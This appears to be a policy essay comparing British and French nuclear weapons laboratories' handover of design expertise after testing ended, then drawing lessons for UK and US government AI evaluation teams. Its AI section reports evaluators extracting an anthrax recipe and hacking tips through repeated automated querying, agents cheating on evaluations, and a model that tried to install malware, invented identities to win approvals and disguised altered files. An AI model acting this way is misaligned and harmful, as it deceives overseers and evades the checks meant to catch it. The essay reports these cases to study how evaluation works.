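Both men were asking politicians to keep paying for French programmes, so a British failure was a convenient example. But the British government has since conceded part of their argument. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Nuclear Enterprise Command Paper* (2024) announced a "national endeavour" to recapitalise the whole enterprise, which would hardly have been necessary if investment had been steady over the previous three decades.

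### Help from the American laboratories

Aldermaston's designers had a great advantage over the French in their access to American colleagues. Under an agreement signed in 1958, Britain and the United States exchange secret information about nuclear weapons, as well as materials and some parts. Specialists from the two countries meet regularly in joint working groups. In 2002 and 2006 AWE took part in subcritical experiments in Nevada. Part of the agreement used to need periodic renewal, but in 2024 the two governments removed the expiry date.

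The National Audit Office's *The Defence Nuclear Enterprise* says Britain and the United States co-operate closely on elements of the warhead, on the Trident missile and on the submarines' reactors.

This exchange can partly make up for the small size of Britain's design team. Britain conducted 45 nuclear tests and the United States more than a thousand, so an engineer at Aldermaston with a puzzling result may find that someone at a laboratory in New Mexico or California has seen something similar. The Americans benefit too, as they did when a British reviewer caught the error that Sandia had missed.

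Britain has also saved money on equipment. AWE's laser, Orion, came into full operation in 2013 and has 12 beams, which heat and compress tiny samples so that physicists can check their simulation codes. The National Ignition Facility, a laser in California, has 192. Salvetti told the 2023 hearing that the British had access to it, so they can train on Orion and also use the much larger American laser.

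Aldermaston risks relying on American judgement instead of developing its own. If senior staff call Los Alamos whenever a question is difficult, newcomers may not learn how to work out the answer themselves. Constant contact could also leave both sides with the same blind spots. Nobody outside the laboratories can tell how far either has happened.

### Astraea

In February 2020 the defence secretary announced a replacement for the Trident warhead. The ministry now calls it Astraea, or the A21. It is the first new British warhead since 1994, so most of AWE's present designers have their first chance to take one from concept to production.

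Few of them can have learned from a nuclear test. Someone who was 30 at the last British test was 58 when the government announced the new warhead, and is about 65 now. The Federation of American Scientists expects Astraea to start replacing the present warhead in the late 2030s, when that person would be about 77. British designers with test experience can therefore help with the early decisions, but hardly any will still be working when AWE has to certify the new warhead.

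The early decisions are taking a long time. In December 2025, almost six years after the announcement, Luke Pollard, a defence minister, told Parliament that Astraea was still in the concept phase. A long concept phase may be good for the few senior people involved, because they have to decide what kind of weapon to build, which nobody learned from refurbishing an old warhead. But this phase gives production engineers and machinists nothing to make.

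The Astraea programme had cost £127 million by March 2022, according to the Federation of American Scientists, or about a fourteenth of the value of the Mensa building. Pollard (2025), in *Project Astrea*, put the whole warhead programme at £15 billion over the present Parliament. That figure also covers new buildings at AWE and maintenance of the existing warhead, and he refused to give Astraea's share, citing national security.

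The government calls the new warhead "sovereign", but it told Parliament in 2024 that AWE would develop it in parallel with the American W93, according to Breaking Defense's *United Kingdom reveals sovereign nuclear warhead name Astraea* (2024). When an MP asked whether Los Alamos and Livermore had played any part, Pollard replied that Britain would design, develop and manufacture the warhead itself. He added that British staff were working with the US Navy and NNSA to keep it compatible with Trident. The British warhead will use the same Mk7 aeroshell as the W93, the casing that protects a warhead as it falls through the atmosphere.

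Both descriptions can be true. Astraea's designers still have to work out what goes inside the aeroshell, and can learn a great deal from doing so, but the Americans decide its size and shape. They will get more practice than they would on a refurbishment, but less than on a completely independent weapon. Their timetable also depends partly on the Americans, because a change to the aeroshell or a long delay to the W93 could affect it.

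AWE will have to judge the new warhead without a nuclear test. The War Zone's *How The U.K. Will Test Its New Nuclear Warhead* reports that the ministry has been expanding its experimental and computing capabilities for this purpose. The methods resemble the American ones, but the Americans have mostly applied theirs to warheads they had tested.

### France's last six tests

French designers had more warning and, eventually, more choice. In 1989, staff at CEA/DAM began discussing how laboratory experiments might replace nuclear tests. Two years later the division started a programme called PALEN, a French acronym for preparing for a limit on testing.

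French weapons designers still expected to have more time for tests when President François Mitterrand announced a moratorium in April 1992. He did so without really consulting the CEA's military applications division or the armed forces, according to CEA/DAM (2025), an official history. The division's director, Roger Baléras, argued that he needed more tests before he could rely on simulation. French officials had studied the trouble that American laboratories ran into after the US moratorium of 1958 to 1961. In 1993 Mitterrand appointed a commission under Admiral Jacques Lanxade, the head of the armed forces, and it agreed with Baléras. But testing did not resume until after Jacques Chirac became president in 1995.

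The division kept its test crews in practice during the moratorium. Salvetti told the 2023 hearing that the division was allowed to prepare one test a year, up to building the container that would have held the device at the bottom of a shaft in the Pacific. This would have preserved a good deal of engineering skill, but it could not do much for the physicists, who would have had no test results to check their predictions against.

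Chirac authorised one last series of tests, and France fired six shots between September 1995 and January 1996. One was to certify the TN 75, a new warhead for submarine missiles, and the other five were to prepare for a future without testing. CEA/DAM wanted to run highly instrumented physics experiments and, above all, to try out what it called a "robust" design.

A robust design tolerates small changes. The TN 75 gave up some of that tolerance to get more performance for its weight. Its designers had started work in 1985 and pushed it as far as they could, because France had only a few submarines and wanted each missile to carry as much as possible. Salvetti said that only nuclear tests had made such extreme designs possible. The robust design stayed further from the point at which it would fail, so a small error in manufacturing or in a simulation would matter less.

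This approach addressed the coming loss of expertise. The division couldn't be sure that designers in 2010 would be as good as those of 1995 at judging a very delicate weapon, so it made sure they would have one that was easier to judge. It could also test the idea while the older designers were still working. American officials later wanted something similar from the Reliable Replacement Warhead, but they had no new tests to support it.

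With the robust design, the French gave up some of the performance they had spent years obtaining. Salvetti acknowledged that the tests caused a good deal of controversy. Britain could not have copied the plan because it had no test site of its own.

### How the French designers handed over

France launched its Simulation programme in 1996 to replace testing. Like American stewardship, it combines simulation codes, very large computers and laboratory experiments that each check only one stage of a weapon's operation.

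Old tests provide the final check, as they do in the United States. Staff simulate a device that France once exploded and compare the calculated energy with the measured energy. The comparison is most convincing if designers have not already adjusted the code to match that test. A laboratory could withhold some results from designers for this purpose, though French officials have not said whether theirs does. Salvetti said in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 71* (2021) that France could hardly have moved to simulation so quickly without its 210 tests.

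CEA/DAM wrote in *Les 20 ans du programme Simulation* (2016) that the main difficulty for a country without tests is training and certifying its experts. Tests used to do both, and a French designer had to succeed in several before taking responsibility for a weapon. The division now considers it harder to know which models and equations to trust than to get a number out of the computer.

Its answer was a formal apprenticeship, in which experienced engineers teach apprentices to choose between models. The apprentices then design laboratory experiments that each resemble one stage of a weapon's operation. They learn on some of these experiments and must prove themselves on others to qualify. This is closer to the old system than a written examination would be, because apprentices have to make predictions that an experiment can prove wrong.

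Practice on the computer also matters. Salvetti said the division had limited a full calculation of a weapon's first stage to about a week, because it would make no sense to tell a designer to come back in a month. At one calculation a week, a designer can try about fifty ideas a year, compared with twelve at one a month.

The division started a project to collect and use existing knowledge in April 1996, three months after the last test. Nearly everyone who had worked on that test would still have been available. The division has published little about what it collected, so the project is hard to compare with Sandia's video archive.

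The new designers had real warheads to work on, one for an air-launched missile and one for submarines. The table shows when each tool became available.

| Year | Experiments and computers | New warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Last nuclear test; Simulation programme begins | |
| 1999 | AIRIX X-ray machine | |
| 2001 | First of a series of supercomputers | |
| 2002 | Prototype of the large laser | |
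| 2007 | | Decision to produce the air-launched warhead |
| 2009 | | Air-launched warhead certified and in service |
| 2014 | Laser Mégajoule and Epure open | |
| 2015 | | Submarine warhead certified |
| 2016 | | Submarine warhead in service |
| 2019 | First fusion experiment on the Laser Mégajoule | |

The Laser Mégajoule, near Bordeaux, is the best-known part of the programme and should eventually have 176 beams. But its dates don't entirely fit the official account, because it opened five years after the division certified the first new warhead and only one year before the second. The designers of both must have relied mainly on AIRIX, the prototype laser and old test results. The Laser Mégajoule came too late to do much for that first group of designers, but it can help to train the next.

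Older designers may also have helped more than the official account suggests. CEA/DAM's chronology shows "old designers" beside the last test and "new designers" beside the warheads guaranteed by simulation. But a designer who was 40 in 1996 would have been only 53 when the division certified the first of those warheads and 59 when it certified the second. New designers may well have led the work, with colleagues who had seen tests still there to tell them when something looked wrong.

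The warheads also had some basis in testing. A summary of the strategy published by Sauvons le climat, a French association, lists three elements: the final tests tried out the robust concept, simulation covers the differences between that concept and a working weapon, and new teams learn to make the judgement. CEA/DAM calls the air-launched warhead the first in the world to be guaranteed by simulation, which is true only if refurbished American warheads are excluded.

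Deciding whether to keep the old TN 75 may have been harder. French officials expect a warhead to last about twenty years, and this one entered service in 1997. The division approved longer lives for it in 2012, 2018 and 2021. Each time, it had to judge how age had affected a very delicate design that lacked the extra margin of the robust warheads.

Work over the next few years will provide more evidence about the handover. France is adapting its submarine warhead for a new version of the missile that carries it, and it plans a new air-launched missile for about 2035. By then, a designer who was 40 at the last test will be 79, and almost everyone who checks the work will have learned the job without nuclear tests.

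### The X-ray facility they share

Britain and France both needed X-ray machines for hydrodynamic tests of mock warheads. In November 2010 they signed a treaty to share them for fifty years. The Teutates treaty came into force on 1 September 2011, according to the UK government's *Treaty between the UK and France relating to joint radiographic/hydrodynamics facilities*. It created a joint facility, Epure, at Valduc in Burgundy and a centre at Aldermaston to develop the equipment.

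France had already decided to build Epure and paid for the first phase itself. It moved the AIRIX X-ray machine there, and the first experiment took place in October 2014. AWE built a second one, Merlin, at Aldermaston, and CEA/DAM's *The UK/French joint technological developments* describes its transfer to Burgundy. With several machines, staff can take pictures from different angles or at different moments. Some experiments use plutonium, but in models smaller than a real weapon, so they release no nuclear energy.

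About 40 of the 100 people who worked at Epure in early 2023 were British. The facility's head must be French, because French law makes that person responsible for nuclear safety, and the deputy is British. Salvetti estimated that sharing the facility would save France €400 million over about fifteen years, half in construction and half in running costs.

Britain and France share the building, but each keeps the shape and materials of its own device secret, even from the colleagues who help operate the X-ray machines. A British physicist can therefore learn from a French one how to get a sharper picture, but they can't discuss whether the weapon in the picture would work. Geleznikoff said it was always good for his staff to have outside counterparts. His staff do gain something from this, but much less than Los Alamos gains when Livermore reviews one of its warheads.

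### Which country managed it better?

On the available evidence, France planned the handover better than Britain did. It started before its last test, changed its weapon designs to suit the people who would have to judge them, and gave apprentices a way to qualify. It also plans recruitment post by post. Salvetti told the 2023 hearing that the division employed about 260 apprentices and students on work placements, partly because many older staff were retiring. AWE may have done some of the same things, but there appears to be no comparable public account of a British handover.

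French designers also had much more continuous work. Someone who joined the French division in 2000 could have worked on two new warheads by 2016 and might still be there for a third in the 2030s, while someone who joined AWE that year waited twenty years for the announcement of a first one and could retire before it enters service. CEA/DAM tries to avoid long gaps by improving missiles in small steps and funding exploratory studies between projects. Salvetti even thought that France was giving its next aircraft carrier nuclear propulsion mainly to keep the skills that its submarines need.

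Funding has probably been steadier in France too. The division works to a fifteen-year plan. Its budget was about €2.5 billion in 2021 and €2.7 billion in 2023, though inflation would account for some of the increase, and its permanent staff grew from 4,500 in 2018 to 4,900 in 2023. About three-quarters of them worked on weapons and simulation. AWE's funding has come in large programmes after years of decline, and a laboratory can't use a sudden increase to hire designers with ten years' experience.

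Britain got more help from the United States than France did. British designers can consult the Americans about classified problems, use the American laser and take part in American experiments. French officials co-operate with American scientists only on basic research, and they prefer to make important parts at home so that they never have to ask the United States for them. This independence cost about €7 billion in public investment over the first twenty years of the Simulation programme. It also means nobody outside France can review a French warhead.

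The division partly makes up for this by letting outside scientists use its equipment. University researchers get about a quarter of the time on the Laser Mégajoule, and the division publishes some of its unclassified work with them. These researchers can find a mistake in the general physics, but not one that affects only the weapon.

Britain's arrangement is sensible for a country with less money and no test site, as long as the Americans remain willing to help. France's cost more but leaves it less exposed to another government's decisions. Neither country had a completely free choice, and France could plan around a last series of tests only because it had its own test site.

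### What outsiders can check

Most of the evidence for French success comes from the people responsible for it. CEA/DAM's *La simulation au service de la garantie de la fiabilité* (2026) states that the simulation programme ensures that French weapons work properly. This may be true, but CEA/DAM designs the weapons, runs the simulations and guarantees the weapons' reliability, and no foreign laboratory has seen enough to dispute the claim.

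Official figures need some care. Salvetti told parliament in 2021 that the TN 75 had taken 23 nuclear tests to develop, and in 2023 that it had taken 26. The division's 2025 history repeats a defence ministry estimate that simulation cut the cost of guaranteeing weapons by 60 percent. Geleznikoff dated that estimate to 2000, three years before construction of the Laser Mégajoule began, so it was mostly a forecast. Both directors say France's court of auditors has praised the state's management of its nuclear programmes, but auditors can't judge whether a warhead would explode.

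*Problems with AWE finances* (2025), an article reposted by the local anti-nuclear group Salisbury CND, reports that the National Audit Office qualified its opinion on the British defence ministry's accounts for 2024–25 because the government had not provided records for AWE's current building projects. This suggests that Parliament may struggle to find out what it has paid for, and the quality of AWE's designers is much harder to audit than its buildings.

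## What carries over to government teams that evaluate AI

Since 2023 Britain and the United States have each set up a small government team to evaluate AI models, which means testing what they can do, how they behave and what risks they pose. Like warhead designers, these evaluators have to judge something complicated that nobody fully understands, and officials rely on their judgment without being able to check it. The American team lost two directors in about three months of 2026, though neither team is old enough to have lost a generation of experts to retirement.

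### Two young institutions

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced the AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, in November 2023. Its parent ministry, DSIT, reported in its annual accounts for 2025 to 2026 that the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a May 2026 New York Times report reprinted by The Indian Express, put its government backing at £360 million and its staff at roughly 100, drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Its annual budget is about £66 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. In October 2026 the government promised an additional £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

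The American team is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* puts CAISI's existing budget at $11 million. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* puts it at $10 million, the same as in the previous two years. A loan raises this year's total to about $15 million, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The loan probably explains why some accounts say the British institute has eight times CAISI's money and others say six. Transformer reports that the British institute has more than three times CAISI's staff, so CAISI probably has about 30 people.

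NIST shrank after the cuts of 2025, with posts in its research programmes falling from 2,675 in fiscal 2025 to 2,450 the next year. The administration had also proposed cutting NIST's fiscal 2026 budget by $325 million, but MeriTalk reported that a House panel rejected the cut. AI posts, however, rose from 81 to 93. In 2025 those 81 posts produced only 67 full-time years of work, and NIST committed $38 million of the $51 million it had received for AI. These figures cover all of NIST's AI work, so they don't show how many evaluators left CAISI that year or what the October shutdown interrupted.

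NIST's budget request for fiscal 2027 would raise CAISI's budget to $27 million and fund 34 new posts, while cutting NIST's total budget by more than half. Most of the new posts would pay either $143,913 or $169,279 a year. With the extra money, CAISI would publish eight evaluation reports in 2027 instead of four. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress in July 2026 that people who can do this work could easily earn more at a company, and that he wanted to attract them for "tours of duty".

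CAISI's purpose has changed more than its budget. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In 2025 the commerce secretary turned it into a "pro-innovation, pro-science" centre, as described in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed its focus areas as the adoption of American AI, competition with China, and security. By October it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its duties now include testing models and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

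In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days, apparently because he had worked for the AI company Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned three months later, and NIST's director took over temporarily, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. In October the administration was reportedly planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, which would be a tenth of CAISI's staff if it has about 30 people.

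The centre still had no permanent head in November, and former officials said it had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The Associated Press also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, which is slightly too broad. In June the centre stopped publishing its assessments of particular models, but NIST has issued guidance under the centre's new name on handling incidents during AI training and evaluation.

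### What evaluators know that reports leave out

If a report records that a model refused a dangerous request, an evaluator also needs to know how hard the team tried to change the model's answer. When a chatbot refused to list what someone would need to make anthrax, the British evaluators used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of questions, and it eventually gave them a recipe. Xander Davies, who leads the team, told the New York Times, "We try really hard to get the answers out." The team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

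A team's chance of finding a harmful behavior depends heavily on how many times it tries. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in every 2,000 attempts, and the attempts are independent. A team that tries 100 times has about a 5 percent chance of seeing it (1 − (1 − 1/2000)^100), while a team that tries 5,000 times has a 92 percent chance. Both teams could truthfully report what they saw and reach opposite conclusions. In practice, some attempts are better than others, so an evaluator also has to judge which approach is worth pursuing and when to give up.

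Evaluators also have to work out why a model failed. The model may be unable to do the task, or the test software may have broken, the time limit may have been too short, or the question may have been faulty. Faulty questions are common even in carefully made tests. In June 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI published a corrected version of its hard mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, after finding errors in 42 percent of the problems. Anyone who had treated every failure as a lack of ability would have underestimated the models.

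A model can also appear to succeed when it has not. Sayash Kapoor, who studies the evaluation of AI agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps), told the Associated Press that a flight may seem correctly booked even though the agent made a huge mistake along the way. Evaluators can find such mistakes only by reading all the steps. CAISI has published a post about agents that cheat on evaluations. An agent that finds the answers online can get the same score as one that solves the problems.

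Reading a model's steps matters more if the model hides what it has done. In a British test, Anthropic's Mythos model tried to install malicious software, invented identities to get people to approve its actions, and rewrote files to make them look harmless. Nobody had told it to do these things, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*. An evaluator who looked only at the finished files could have missed the deception.

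Some of this knowledge is explicit. The custom algorithm is software that a new colleague can copy in seconds, and a team can write a checklist of common faults in tests. The tacit part is probably the judgement about when to spend another day on a surprising result. Nobody appears to have studied AI evaluators the way MacKenzie and Spinardi studied weapons designers, so it is hard to say how large that part is.

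### Comparing designers and evaluators

The training time for evaluators in this table is an inference. Government AI evaluation is only about three years old, so nobody could have needed ten years to learn it, and Davies was leading a team at 25.

| | Warhead designers | Government AI evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Time to train | Five to ten years, by their own estimates | Probably one or two years |
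| How fast knowledge goes out of date | Slowly; test data stay useful for decades | Quickly; a hard benchmark can become useless in about a year |
| Supply of practice | No nuclear tests since the 1990s | New models every month |
| Competing employers | Few need the same skill | AI companies, which pay more |
| Access to the object studied | The government owns the warheads | Companies own most models and give access voluntarily |
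| Secrecy | Nearly all the work is classified | Britain publishes much of its research; the United States now publishes less |

The clearest difference is in practice, because a new AI evaluator can take part in more tests in a year than most weapons designers did in a career. A designer might have had only a handful of nuclear tests in a decade, and none after testing ended. The British institute tested more than 30 models in roughly its first two and a half years, or about one a month.

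But a nuclear test also showed designers whether their prediction was right, and an AI evaluation often does not. If an evaluation team gets a model to do something dangerous, it knows the model can do it. If the team fails, the model may be incapable, or the team may not have found the right approach. Evaluators may not learn which is true until a criminal or another laboratory succeeds. They could therefore practise constantly and still not know how much they miss.

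The other large difference is that AI test results go out of date much faster. American weapons designers still compare their simulation codes with tests from the 1980s, because the physics hasn't changed. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reported that the best score on Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest problems, was about 5 percent in July 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent, and Epoch declared the test saturated, meaning it could no longer separate the best models. Epoch had corrected the problems in between, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but the corrections can't account for most of the rise. A specialist who had spent those 14 months learning to interpret Tier 4 scores would have had to start again with another test.

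A simple calculation shows why this affects staffing. Suppose an employee learns one unit of useful knowledge each year, and a fixed share, d, of what they already know goes out of date. After n years they have

K = (1 − (1 − d)^n) / d

units, and they can never have more than 1/d. The table compares a loss of 5 percent a year, which might suit weapons work, with a loss of 50 percent, which might suit AI evaluation. Both rates are guesses.

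| | 5 percent a year | 50 percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the maximum after two years | 10 percent | 75 percent |
| Share of the maximum after ten years | 40 percent | Nearly 100 percent |
| Knowledge lost in a year without practice | 5 percent | 50 percent |

If knowledge goes out of date this quickly, an evaluation team can recover from an ordinary departure much sooner than a weapons laboratory can, because a good recruit nearly catches up in two years. But a long interruption harms the team far more than it would a laboratory, because an evaluator who spends a year on other work misses a year of new models, while a weapons designer would still know almost everything that mattered.

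The calculation is too simple because it assumes that all knowledge goes out of date at the same rate. A trick that gets past one model's safeguards may stop working within weeks, but the habit of asking whether a test is broken should last a career. Experienced evaluators are therefore probably more valuable than the table implies.

### Which remedies should transfer

Nobody has tested the weapons laboratories' remedies on AI evaluation teams, so these judgements are all inferences.

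Having each evaluator overlap with a successor should work well and cost much less than in the laboratories, where managers wanted successors two to three years early. If 30 evaluators each served a two-year tour, 15 would leave every year. A three-month overlap for each would require about four extra posts, or roughly $600,000 a year in salaries at the rates NIST proposed. The overlap would be easy to arrange because the end of a tour is known in advance. It wouldn't have helped when Burns left, since nobody can hand over much in four days.

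There are hardly any retired AI evaluators to bring back, so a pool of former staff would mostly be people who had moved to AI companies. Their new jobs would keep them more up to date than retired weapons designers, but they would have an obvious conflict of interest if they came back to test their employer's model. A government could still ask them to train recruits or review tests of other companies' models, though reviewing those tests could give them confidential information about a rival. The removal of Burns suggests that the White House may not accept such people anyway.

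A complete record of how a model behaved could be worth keeping, although an old score is of little use for evaluating a new model. Evaluators who learn about a new kind of cheating could search old records to find out whether earlier models had done it too, just as Livermore's physicists got new results from old test films. Evaluators should also record what they tried without success, which published reports tend to leave out. Keeping these records is easier for AI teams than it was for Sandia, because AI teams' work is already in searchable files. A large archive could still go unused if nobody has time to consult it.

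Evaluators have more models than they can test, so unlike weapons designers, they don't need exercises to stay in practice. But they could use exercises to measure how much they miss. A separate group could plant 20 dangerous behaviours in a model and ask the team to find them. If the team found only 14, it would know not to fully trust a clean result from its usual tests. Planted behaviours might be easier to find than ones that arise during training, so the exercise would probably overstate how much the team catches.

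Checks by a second team should transfer best. Different people try different approaches, and one that works once is enough to show that a safeguard has failed. The British and American teams already have an agreement to share research and model testing. Transformer notes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with recent models list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI, the American team. CAISI may have reported problems privately, but the difference suggests that the British team is doing more of the work. Two teams that use the same software and follow each other's methods would also tend to miss the same problems, as two weapons laboratories might.

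Stable funding matters, but a stable budget can also be small. CAISI's is $10 million a year for three years, yet the number and ability of the models to test have grown enormously. Britain has provided more money, in large amounts that include £240 million in 2025. A team can spend such money usefully only if it can recruit quickly. New AI evaluators need less training than weapons designers, so a sudden increase in funding should produce useful staff sooner.

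CAISI probably needs a stable mandate even more than stable funding. A researcher who gives up a higher salary to test models for dangerous abilities may not stay if the job turns into promoting American exports or if nobody is allowed to read the results. The Chiles Commission made a similar point in its first recommendation.

The United States employs its weapons designers through contractors, which could also be a useful model for AI evaluation. This arrangement kept the federal cuts of 2025 from reaching the designers directly. CAISI's evaluators are government employees and have no such protection. The government could pay a university or non-profit organisation to run an evaluation laboratory under a long contract. The laboratory could pay more than NIST, and a new administration would find it harder to replace the staff. But it would still depend on the government for money, and officials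 would need enough expertise to judge its work.

### Weapons experts who test AI models

NNSA works on nuclear weapons and also tests AI models. In *Testimony Statement of Teresa Robbins*, Robbins (2025), then the agency's acting administrator, told Congress that NNSA was using "innovative red-teaming techniques" to reduce the risk that someone would use AI to develop a weapon of mass destruction. Red-teaming means attacking a system deliberately to find its weaknesses. Robbins said that NNSA's counterterrorism office, which draws on decades of experience with nuclear weapons, was concerned that AI could make nuclear expertise easier to obtain. She did not say which models the agency had tested or what it had found.

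CAISI could not easily do this work itself. It leads only unclassified evaluations, and the risks it lists are in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. It is supposed to coordinate with the Energy Department, which includes NNSA. Much of the information needed to grade a model's answers about nuclear weapons is classified, so CAISI and the AI companies have to rely on people with clearances.

The rest of this argument is an inference from what happened in the weapons programme. Suppose a model gives two plausible answers to a practical question about making a weapon, and one of them would waste a builder's time. A computer scientist might consider both equally dangerous, while someone who has done the work would know that only one is dangerous. If nobody with that experience is available for the test, the company may block harmless questions from nuclear engineers or release a model that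 gives real help to a terrorist.

The Nth Country Experiment depended on the same kind of judgement, because only experienced designers could tell the three physicists whether their bomb would have worked. An AI model could now produce designs much faster than the physicists did, but someone would still have to judge whether those designs would work.

NNSA's best AI testers may include machinists, chemists and explosives specialists as well as physicists. A terrorist or a new nuclear state would probably want a fairly simple bomb, and would need the most help with making parts and doing experiments. The loss of designers who have seen a nuclear test may therefore not be the main danger for AI evaluation. An office that recruits only designers may underestimate how much a model could help with the practical work.

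These specialists could write questions and marking guides before they retire, and other people could use them for a while. But a marking guide covers only the answers its writers expected. As models improve, their answers will include methods that the guide does not mention, and an evaluator will need to judge those without its help. The specialists are also in demand for the new warheads and for pit production, so AI testing may lose them to that work long before they retire.

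### The case against the comparison

The best argument against learning from the weapons laboratories is that AI evaluators are much easier to replace. The government would have nowhere to hire new warhead designers if all the American ones left. But if all 30 or so people at CAISI left, thousands of people in companies and universities would still know how to test an AI model. Many of them do it every day, often with better computers and earlier access to the models. The government could rebuild its team in a year or two if it paid enough. On this view, the idea of uninvention does not apply to AI evaluation, and a long overlap between departing staff and their replacements, or an elaborate archive, would be a waste of money.

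This is largely right about technical skill but less convincing about independent judgement, because many of the possible replacements work for the companies whose models need testing. Sunak, who created the British institute, said that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". A government that had lost its evaluators would also find it harder to choose new ones, because it needs people who can recognise a good candidate and tell when a company's explanation is incomplete. Independent evaluation firms can supply some of this judgement, but the Associated Press notes that AI companies can limit the firms' access and stop using them.

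Critics can also argue that skill is not CAISI's main problem. Transformer describes CAISI's technical staff as some of the strongest in Washington. They include Paul Christiano, who used to lead model alignment work at OpenAI. Yet CAISI played only a small part in the government's decision to restrict two of Anthropic's most advanced models in 2026. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reports that a new White House programme on AI and cybersecurity left CAISI out. Better mentoring would not have changed either decision.

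The annual assessment gives the directors of the weapons laboratories a formal way to make officials listen, and CAISI has no equivalent. The bill that a House committee approved in June 2026 would write CAISI into law and authorise $20 million a year for it, which would make it harder to abolish. But officials could still ignore its findings, and under the present arrangement the public might never learn of them.
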